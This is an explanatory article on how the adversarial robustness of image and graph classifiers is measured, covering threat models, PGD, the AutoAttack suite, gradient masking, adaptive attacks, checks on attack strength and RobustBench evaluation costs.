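# Attack suites and attack-free proxy metrics as measures of adversarial robustness

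## What is adversarial robustness, and why is it hard to measure?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's resistance to inputs chosen to make it fail. Much of the work on it concerns image classifiers. In a typical case from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a network labels a photograph "whale", then labels it "turtle" after a slight change to the pixels. The changed photograph is an adversarial input (many papers write "adversarial example"), and the change is a perturbation.

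Researchers usually measure robustness by running attacks, which are algorithms that search for adversarial inputs, and counting the inputs on which the attacks fail. A careful evaluation uses an attack suite, a set of different attacks in which an input counts as broken if any attack succeeds. It may add an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat a particular defence using full knowledge of it. These evaluations take time and can still miss failures, so other researchers have proposed proxy metrics, scores that are quick to compute and meant to predict robustness without running the attacks of interest. Many of these are attack-free proxies, which involve no search for adversarial inputs. Whether such a score can replace an attack depends on what robustness is and what the score is meant to predict.

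### Threat models, norms and budgets

No model resists every possible change to its input. If the attacker is allowed to replace a photograph of a whale with one of a turtle, "turtle" is the right answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and is trying to achieve.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query the model and read its answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but evaluators assume it mainly because it tests a system against worst-case adversaries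 (NIST, 2025). Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

For images, the rule about permitted changes usually limits their size. A perturbation δ has one entry for each number in the input. Its Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and its maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute entry. The threat model allows every δ whose norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, sets the budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, at 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm.

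These two budgets allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the Euclidean budget but is about 16 times the maximum-norm budget.

The budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker may rotate or recolour a picture. With language models, the attacker usually writes or edits text, and no norm applies. Evaluators then report an attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack makes the model fail.

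### Minimal perturbation and robust accuracy

A classifier f turns an input x into one raw score for each class k, the logit fₖ(x), and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The gap between the top logit and the runner-up is the logit margin. For an input x with correct class y, the size of the minimal perturbation is

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ over all δ for which the top class of f(x + δ) is not y,

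where p names the norm. Some papers call d(x) the input margin. If the model gets x wrong to begin with, d(x) is zero. Robust accuracy at budget ε, over N test inputs, is

R(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / N.

At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it cannot rise as ε grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the whole function the robustness–perturbation curve and objects to benchmarks that measure it at a single ε, because the curves of two models can cross.

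### Why exact measurement is out of reach

Robustness is hard to measure because d(x) is defined as a minimum. Ordinary accuracy is an average, so a random sample of test inputs estimates it well, but robustness depends on the worst allowed change, and random changes are a very poor guide to the worst one. For example, suppose a linear score adds up 3,072 inputs with weights of +1 or −1, and each input can shift by 0.01. Shifts in random directions typically move the score by about 0.55, while an attacker who chooses every direction to lower the score can reduce it by 30.7. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the weakness of real models similarly: where a model relies on many weak features, a perturbation within a maximum-norm budget can push all of them in the harmful direction at once.

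An exact answer exists in principle for one large family of networks, those built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we fix which of these two cases holds for every unit, the network becomes linear, and a linear program can find the nearest adversarial input in the maximum norm. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) identifies this splitting into cases as the bottleneck and addresses it with Reluplex, an algorithm that delays the splitting as long as it can. Reluplex verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, but it can take a few hours for a single input on a network of about that size, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*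 (2018).

Better algorithms help, but measuring robustness exactly is provably hard. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that, for ReLU classifiers, deciding whether an adversarial input exists within the budget is NP-complete, and deciding whether none exists is coNP-complete. Running the model on a proposed adversarial input is enough to check it, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the network.

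Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the minimal perturbation to within a factor of about 0.99 ln n for a network of n neurons, which is about 9 for ten thousand neurons. Perturbations here are measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows, under a standard complexity assumption, that even with noise added to every weight, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network.

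These theorems are about the hardest networks, and a given network may be much easier. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes verification algorithms as having matured, with exact verifiers that use logical constraint solving, mixed-integer programming or branch-and-bound search. Developers enter their verifiers in a yearly competition, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. A question in the competition might be whether an image is safe at a given ε on a given network. The rules cap the total time for a set of related questions at six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes each for a set of 100. A tool that runs out of time on a question gets no points for it.

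### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Computing d(x) exactly is infeasible for large networks, so evaluators bound or estimate it. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If it finds an adversarial input at distance 0.6, then d(x) is at most 0.6. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer. A proxy gives an estimate, which may be too high or too low.

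Over a test set, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and verifiers give a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly. At a given perturbation budget, an attack suite breaks 45 of them and a verifier certifies 30 others. Robust accuracy on these images is then between 30 and 55 percent, because the remaining 25 have been neither broken nor certified.

A linear classifier is simple enough to show all of this against a known answer. Let it have two inputs and two classes, and let

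s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b

be the logit of class A minus the logit of class B. The model answers A while s is positive. At the input in question A is correct and s = 2, so 2 is also the logit margin. How far is the boundary, where s = 0? In the Euclidean norm, s falls fastest along the direction of the weights (3, 4). That vector has length 5, so s falls by 5 for each unit of distance, and the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away. In the maximum norm the attacker may lower both inputs by the full ε at once. That lowers s by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, and the distance is 2/7, about 0.29. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general formula: divide the score by the Euclidean length of the weights for the Euclidean norm, and by the sum of their absolute values for the maximum norm.

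Suppose an attack steps directly against the gradient. It changes the input by (−0.24, −0.32), which has a Euclidean length of 0.4, and the answer flips just beyond that point, so the attack has found the true distance. A weaker attack that changes only x₁ has to move it by 2/3. This also produces an adversarial input, so 0.67 is a correct upper bound on the true distance. But an evaluator who ran only the weaker attack with a budget of ε = 0.5 would wrongly count the input as robust.

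A certificate requires a proven limit on how fast s can fall. A limit of 5 gives a certificate of 2/5 = 0.4, which is exact. If the best limit anyone can prove is 8, the certificate is 2/8 = 0.25. This is still correct, since no change shorter than 0.25 alters the answer, but it leaves open whether a change between 0.25 and 0.4 could.

The simplest proxy is the logit margin, which is 2. The margin is not a distance, because doubling the weights and b raises it to 4 without changing any answer or the distance of 0.4. Dividing the margin by the length of the gradient at x removes this dependence on scale and gives 2/5, the exact distance. The result is exact only because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. On a curved function, the slope at x may be steeper than the slope on the way to the boundary, which makes the estimate too small, or gentler, which makes it too large.

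The same gaps occur in real networks. For one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average perturbation of 0.023 (as a fraction of the image's length) with their own attack, 0.024 with an older and much slower one, and 0.12 with a quick attack that takes a single gradient step. Using only the quick attack would have overstated the network's robustness about fivefold. For GoogLeNet, a larger network, the quick attack's figure was about 25 times the figure from their own attack.

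Strong attacks can get much closer to the exact distance. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances for small networks, and a pool of seven attacks overestimated them by 2 to 5 percent on average. But nobody can repeat this check on a large network, because its exact distances are unknown.

Certificates tend to be looser. On small networks, the certified bounds that Weng and colleagues computed in *Towards Fast Computation* were two to three times smaller than the exact minimum, but more than 10,000 times faster to compute. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in current verifiers, which either approximate the bounds or use more computation to get a complete answer. Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard because these often badly underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

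### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on images follow the model's gradient, the direction in input space in which its score or its loss changes fastest. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. It can arise by accident or by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that cause it through steps with no usable derivative, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later breaks.

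One line of code that rounds s up to the next tenth is enough to mask the linear classifier's gradient. The model gives the same answers as before, so the boundary is still 0.4 away, but the score is now a staircase whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack fails because it has no direction to follow, and the margin divided by the gradient is infinite. An attack that ignores gradients and compares scores at points some way apart still succeeds, because the score still falls from step to step. A certificate based on slope remains valid but becomes useless, because the score can drop by a tenth over an arbitrarily small distance, which makes zero the only safe bound.

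Gradient masking can cause both attacks and proxies to overestimate robustness. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), which also uses a staircase function, shows this for CLEVER, a proxy built on sampled gradients.

### Why people want cheaper measures

Adversarial robustness is hard to measure partly because running attacks takes a lot of computation. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack, the fixed suite of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, makes up to 7,566 passes through the model for each input, while computing a logit margin takes one pass.

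Human labour may matter more, because evaluators who suspect gradient masking have to design an attack that gets around it, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls an "often non-obvious and time consuming task". RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding models with zero gradients, models with random components and models that run an optimisation loop for each answer. For these models, Croce and colleagues know of no standard evaluation that works reliably across techniques.

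Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also object in principle to measuring robustness with attacks, because the result depends on the strength of both the model and the attack. They introduced CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* because they wanted a score that depends only on the model.

### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that a proxy "predicts" robustness can mean that the proxy ranks models correctly, estimates how robust each one is, or guarantees some level of robustness. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

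For ordering, researchers report a correlation between the proxy and robust accuracy over a set of models. Three coefficients are in common use, and all run from −1 to 1:

- Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For proxy scores aᵢ and robust accuracies bᵢ with means ā and b̄, it is Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²).
- Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of values, so only the order counts.
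- Kendall's τ looks at every pair of models. It is the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs (when there are no ties).

Suppose four models have robust accuracies of 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent, and a proxy gives them scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3. The proxy ranks the top two in the wrong order, and Pearson's r is 0.60, Spearman's ρ is 0.80 and Kendall's τ is 0.67. Correlations from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same coefficient. The result also depends on the choice of models, because the coefficient can be high for a mix of undefended and heavily defended models even if the proxy cannot order the models within either group.

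The ranking of models by robustness depends on the perturbation budget ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the Euclidean norm, and all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two places in the maximum norm. A proxy that gives each model a single score for all ε cannot match all of these rankings.

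Estimating a level is a harder test for a proxy. A proxy whose values are always exactly double the true distances correlates perfectly with them on all three coefficients, but it overstates the robustness of every model. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to use at a given ε needs the level. The level is also hard to check for large models, because the "true" robust accuracy in these comparisons comes from an attack and is therefore an upper bound. If masked gradients inflate both the attack's estimate and the proxy's in the same way, the two will agree and both be too high.

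Guaranteeing robustness requires a proven lower bound, which neither attacks nor attack-free proxies provide. An input may still be unsafe if an attack suite fails to break it, however strong the suite is. A successful attack does produce an actual failure that anyone can check by running the model, which an attack-free proxy never does.

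## How does an attack suite measure robustness?

An attack suite gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how tight that bound is depends on how well the attacks search for adversarial examples. Most suites start from the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD treats the search for an adversarial input as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and looks for the allowed change that raises it most. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. In the form described by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, PGD runs as follows for a maximum-norm budget ε:

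1. Start at the input x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every number in the input by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If any number is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and check whether the model's answer has changed.

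As a formula, with Π for the projection and L for the loss,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ).

Suppose a linear classifier has the score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, with s = 2 at the input, ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1. Each step lowers both inputs by 0.1 and so lowers s by 0.7. The score falls from 2 to 1.3, then 0.6, then −0.1, so the predicted class changes on the third step. A fourth step would move each input 0.4 from its starting value, and the projection would bring that distance back to 0.3. A single step of size 0.3 would have worked equally well, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. On a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, and many small steps can follow those changes.

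PGD can still stop at a local maximum, a point from which every small step lowers the loss even though the loss is higher somewhere else. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but accepted that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist.

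They also used PGD as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting adversarial inputs correctly. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained this way, but it fails for networks with masked gradients.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. Their suite, AutoAttack, addresses both and adds two attacks that search differently. It has no settings for the evaluator to tune, which removes a common source of error.

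The first attack, APGD with cross-entropy, is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the models.

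A better step size does not help if the loss is flat. For a model with two classes and a logit margin of m, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 2, the multiplier is 0.12. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the model's answers, but it raises the margin to 200 and shrinks the multiplier to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD stops moving.

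The second attack is APGD with a loss that does not depend on scale, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive only when the model gives a wrong answer. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss that aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On 35 of 36 models for colour images, the targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one.

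FAB, the third attack, searches for the nearest adversarial input instead of any adversarial input within the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves toward the closest point on it. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it can still make progress when the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero.

Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the model's scores toward a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It can therefore make progress even when the model's scores are rounded and so change in steps.

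Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255 show why they combined the attacks. The first network uses Mądry's adversarial training. The Atzmon and Chan networks are named after their lead researchers. K-winners-take-all is a defence that deliberately makes the gradient useless. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' own figure |
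|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Chan | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The three gradient attacks gave nearly the same result on the adversarially trained network. On the other networks, at least one attack failed badly. FAB broke no images on the k-winners-take-all network, while Square Attack broke most of them. An evaluator who had picked one attack in advance could have been wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

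Like any attack suite, AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its attacks succeeds, because one successful attack is enough to show that the model is not robust on that input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the same rule, taking the best attack for each image, which is stricter than taking the best attack overall. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 and 2 out of four, and another breaks images 2 and 3. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50 percent, but only image 4 survives both, so the right figure is 25 percent.

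The rule can count chance errors as successful attacks when the model is random. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that got 5 to 10 percent of its answers wrong by chance when given the same unaltered image repeatedly. With enough attempts, any image would count as broken on such a model. For random models, Croce and Hein instead average over five runs and take the attack that does best on average.

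Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the designers' figure, which they had obtained using 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein recommended the suite as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

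### How adaptive attacks became the standard

By then, evaluators had learned that an attack designed for ordinary networks may be a poor test of a defended one. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no designers of defences tested them with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen.

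Their attacks restored the gradient in one of three ways. If a step in the model has no usable derivative, the attacker runs the model normally but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. For the linear classifier with a rounded score, the attacker ignores the rounding and recovers the gradient (3, 4). If the model uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a long internal computation makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem using other variables that avoid the computation.

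One of the broken defences was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and 80 percent when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0 and 30 percent. A network with adversarial training alone kept 47 percent accuracy under their attacks, so adding the encoding had made it less robust, probably because the designers had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their claimed robustness.

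Two years later, most designers were writing adaptive attacks against their own defences, but the results were still wrong. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, reported on every one, and got past them all. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any single point is useless to an attacker. The designers claimed 50.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent.

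Tramèr and colleagues broke another defence, a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, mostly by running attacks for longer and repeating them. Its designers had reported 48.4 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.01, after running PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26 percent. It fell to 20 percent with 50 steps, 10 percent with 250 steps, and 7 percent with three attempts per image. A few repetitions of a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0 percent.

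A third defence combined several networks using error-correcting codes, and its designers claimed 57 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They had also reported nearly 40 percent at a budget of 0.5, which should have been a warning because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then get more than about 10 percent right across ten equally common classes. The reported accuracy was too high because a series of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. Once Tramèr and colleagues removed these steps from the attack's calculation and improved the search, accuracy fell below 5 percent.

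Not every defence fell to zero. The stronger version of one that uses a separate detector for each class fell from a claimed 55 percent to 37 percent. Another, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57 to 43.9 percent, close to the 42.5 percent that the same network scores without the defence. The study therefore shows that the original evaluations were too optimistic, but it leaves open whether some of the underlying ideas can help.

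### Why Tramèr's group held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated

Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques, but no single technique would have broken all thirteen defences. The hard part was working out what each defence did and choosing a loss function to suit it.

The defence with a detector for each class shows the difficulty. One version accepts an answer only if the detector for that class gives the image a high enough score. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier, and then they tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong classes. This wasted much of the budget, because only the detector for the chosen class mattered. Tramèr and colleagues raised the detector score for only one wrong class at a time, and accuracy fell from 30 to 11 percent. The original attack's loss did not measure what the attacker needed, so running that attack for longer would not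 have fixed the problem.

They also argued that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, which they call an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem. Their example was AutoAttack, which had been run on four of the same defences. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial inputs.

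The argument is convincing for any fixed attack or suite, but it does not rule out a system that studies each defence and writes a new attack for it. In 2020 only people could do this, and researchers now also ask AI agents to do it.

### A second domain: graph networks

All but one of the thirteen defences were for images, so the problem might have been specific to image classifiers. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) tested this on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, for example sorting papers by topic using the citations between them. The attacker adds or deletes links, and the budget limits how many.

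They sorted 49 published defences into categories and took seven that covered the main approaches, usually the most cited in each category. They chose these before running any experiment, so they could not have picked defences because they had proved easy to break. They also tuned the settings to make the defences more robust, since many did poorly with their published settings.

Researchers in this field usually tested a defence by attacking an ordinary graph network and applying the resulting changes to the defended one. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared this non-adaptive test with adaptive attacks, which are written for each defence, using a score that summarises accuracy over a range of budgets. The adaptive attacks lowered the score by 40 percent on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network, and most of the rest did about as well as it did.

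The worst case was SVD-GCN, which simplifies the graph to filter out suspicious links before classifying it. Standard attacks used up their allowed changes on links that the filter removed. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter with a smooth approximation that estimates how likely each new link is to get through, and used it to choose the links. They then tested the altered graph on the real defence. Changing 2 percent of the links in the citation graph Cora ML brought accuracy below 24 percent.

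A first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for SVD-GCN. To save others some of this work, the group published its altered graphs as a quick test for new defences, but it warns that SVD-GCN would have partly passed this test if the collection had not included attacks made for it. The evidence comes mainly from two small graphs, and some defences did better on one than on the other. Even so, the pattern is the same as for images, though the data and attacks are different.

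### Checking that the attack works

If an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of a weak attack:

- A single gradient step does better than many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails to break every input.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack misses.
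- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some obfuscated gradients show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged this possibility.

A more direct check is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter the defended network so that each test image has a known adversarial input, then see whether the attack finds one. For each image, they sample random points well inside the budget and a few points exactly at its edge. They then replace the network's last layer with one trained to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in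 another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial input for the original image, because it lies within the budget and gets a different answer. The evaluator then runs the original attack on the altered network. A sound attack should succeed on nearly every image, and they set the pass mark at 95 percent.

The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences. The test suggested that the other two were also weaker than reported, and stronger attacks confirmed this. For one, the original attack found the planted input for only 4 percent of images because a coding error left part of the network changing during the attack. Fixing the error and using more PGD steps reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less. The other defence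 was a detector, which the original attack was not designed to evade. A new attack reduced its robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the designers had set the attack to move images away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the altered network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted inputs were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded on more than 75 percent of images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate of random guessing alongside the attack's. An attack must pass the test to be trustworthy, but passing is not enough, since the real adversarial inputs may be harder to find than the planted ones.

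A failed test does not show what is wrong with the attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) look for the fault by monitoring the optimisation as it runs. They define six indicators of failure, each with a remedy.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computer cannot calculate it | Use a smooth approximation of the faulty step |
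| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over random draws |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial input but returns a later point that is not one | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
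| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

Silent success was a new finding that affected the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries. An evaluator can fix the first four problems more or less mechanically. The last two usually require a new loss designed for the defence, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate. They compare their method to software testing because it can find known kinds of bugs, but an evaluation with no warnings may still have missed a stronger attack.

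### RobustBench and the cost of a full run

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboard so that results from different papers are comparable. Its maintainers were concerned that designers would build defences specifically against AutoAttack, so the project also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags its own result as possibly too high. RobustBench describes the two kinds of attack as complementary. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that the leaderboard shows each model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found. The second figure is the better estimate because each evaluation gives an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the closest to it.

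RobustBench remains the main reference in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) both call it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but they also point out gaps. The leaderboard has no undefended models, so a reader cannot see how much ordinary accuracy a defence gives up. Its entries also differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data, which makes it hard to tell whether a high score comes from a better training method or from more resources.

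The top of the leaderboard shows the size of this effect. In a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from about 2024, which Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, the leading model has a robust accuracy of 71.07 percent, compared with 44 percent for Mądry's network in Croce and Hein's tests. The leading model's developers used an extra 50 million synthetic images to train it, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

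For each image, AutoAttack performs one cross-entropy run, nine DLR runs and nine FAB runs of 100 steps each, plus up to 5,000 queries for Square Attack. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that makes 19 million gradient steps and up to 50 million queries. On hardware that can classify 1,000 images a second, these 69 million forward passes alone would take about 19 hours, while measuring ordinary accuracy would take ten seconds. Weak models take less time to evaluate, since an evaluator can stop attacking an image once an attack on it succeeds.

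Defences that slow a model down also slow attacks on it. One detector in the study by Tramèr and colleagues runs PGD on every image, and their first attack on it needed several minutes per image. At three minutes each, 10,000 images would take about three weeks on one machine. They found a faster search only after working out how the detector made its decisions.

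## How wrong can an attack-based measurement be?

Researchers usually test a proxy by comparing it with robust accuracy under a standard attack suite such as AutoAttack. This figure is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and it can fall whenever someone adds a better attack to the suite.

An upper bound on robustness may be good enough for evaluating a proxy that only ranks models. If a suite overstated every model's robustness by 5 points, their order would still be correct. But if it overstated the robustness of only some models, the order could be wrong, and a proxy that ranked them correctly could score badly.

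### Small errors on adversarially trained models

AutoAttack's known errors are small on the leading RobustBench models. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, ran a new attack on 105 of the leaderboard's models in the maximum norm. PGD stays within the perturbation budget at every step, which can trap it at a local maximum, so their attack temporarily exceeds the budget. With a budget of 8/255, it runs in 30-step periods and allows changes of up to 12/255 for the first ten steps of the first period, 10/255 in the second and 9/255 in the third. After every step, it clips the changes in a copy of the image to the real budget and checks whether that copy fools the model.

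The new attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of the 105 models. Pan and colleagues list individual figures for 50 of them, and the largest correction is 0.71 percentage points. For the 30 CIFAR-10 models in the list, the average correction is 0.14 points. Only two of the 435 pairs of these models change order, so Kendall's τ between the two attacks is 0.99. In the larger of the two swaps, one model led the other by 68.06 to 67.73 percent under AutoAttack but trailed it by 67.35 to 67.55 percent under the new attack.

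For one model, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had not. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 random seeds, and it failed every time on ten of them, which suggests that the misses were mostly not due to unlucky seeds. Still, both methods rely heavily on gradients and may miss some of the same adversarial inputs, so a small correction does not prove that little error remains.

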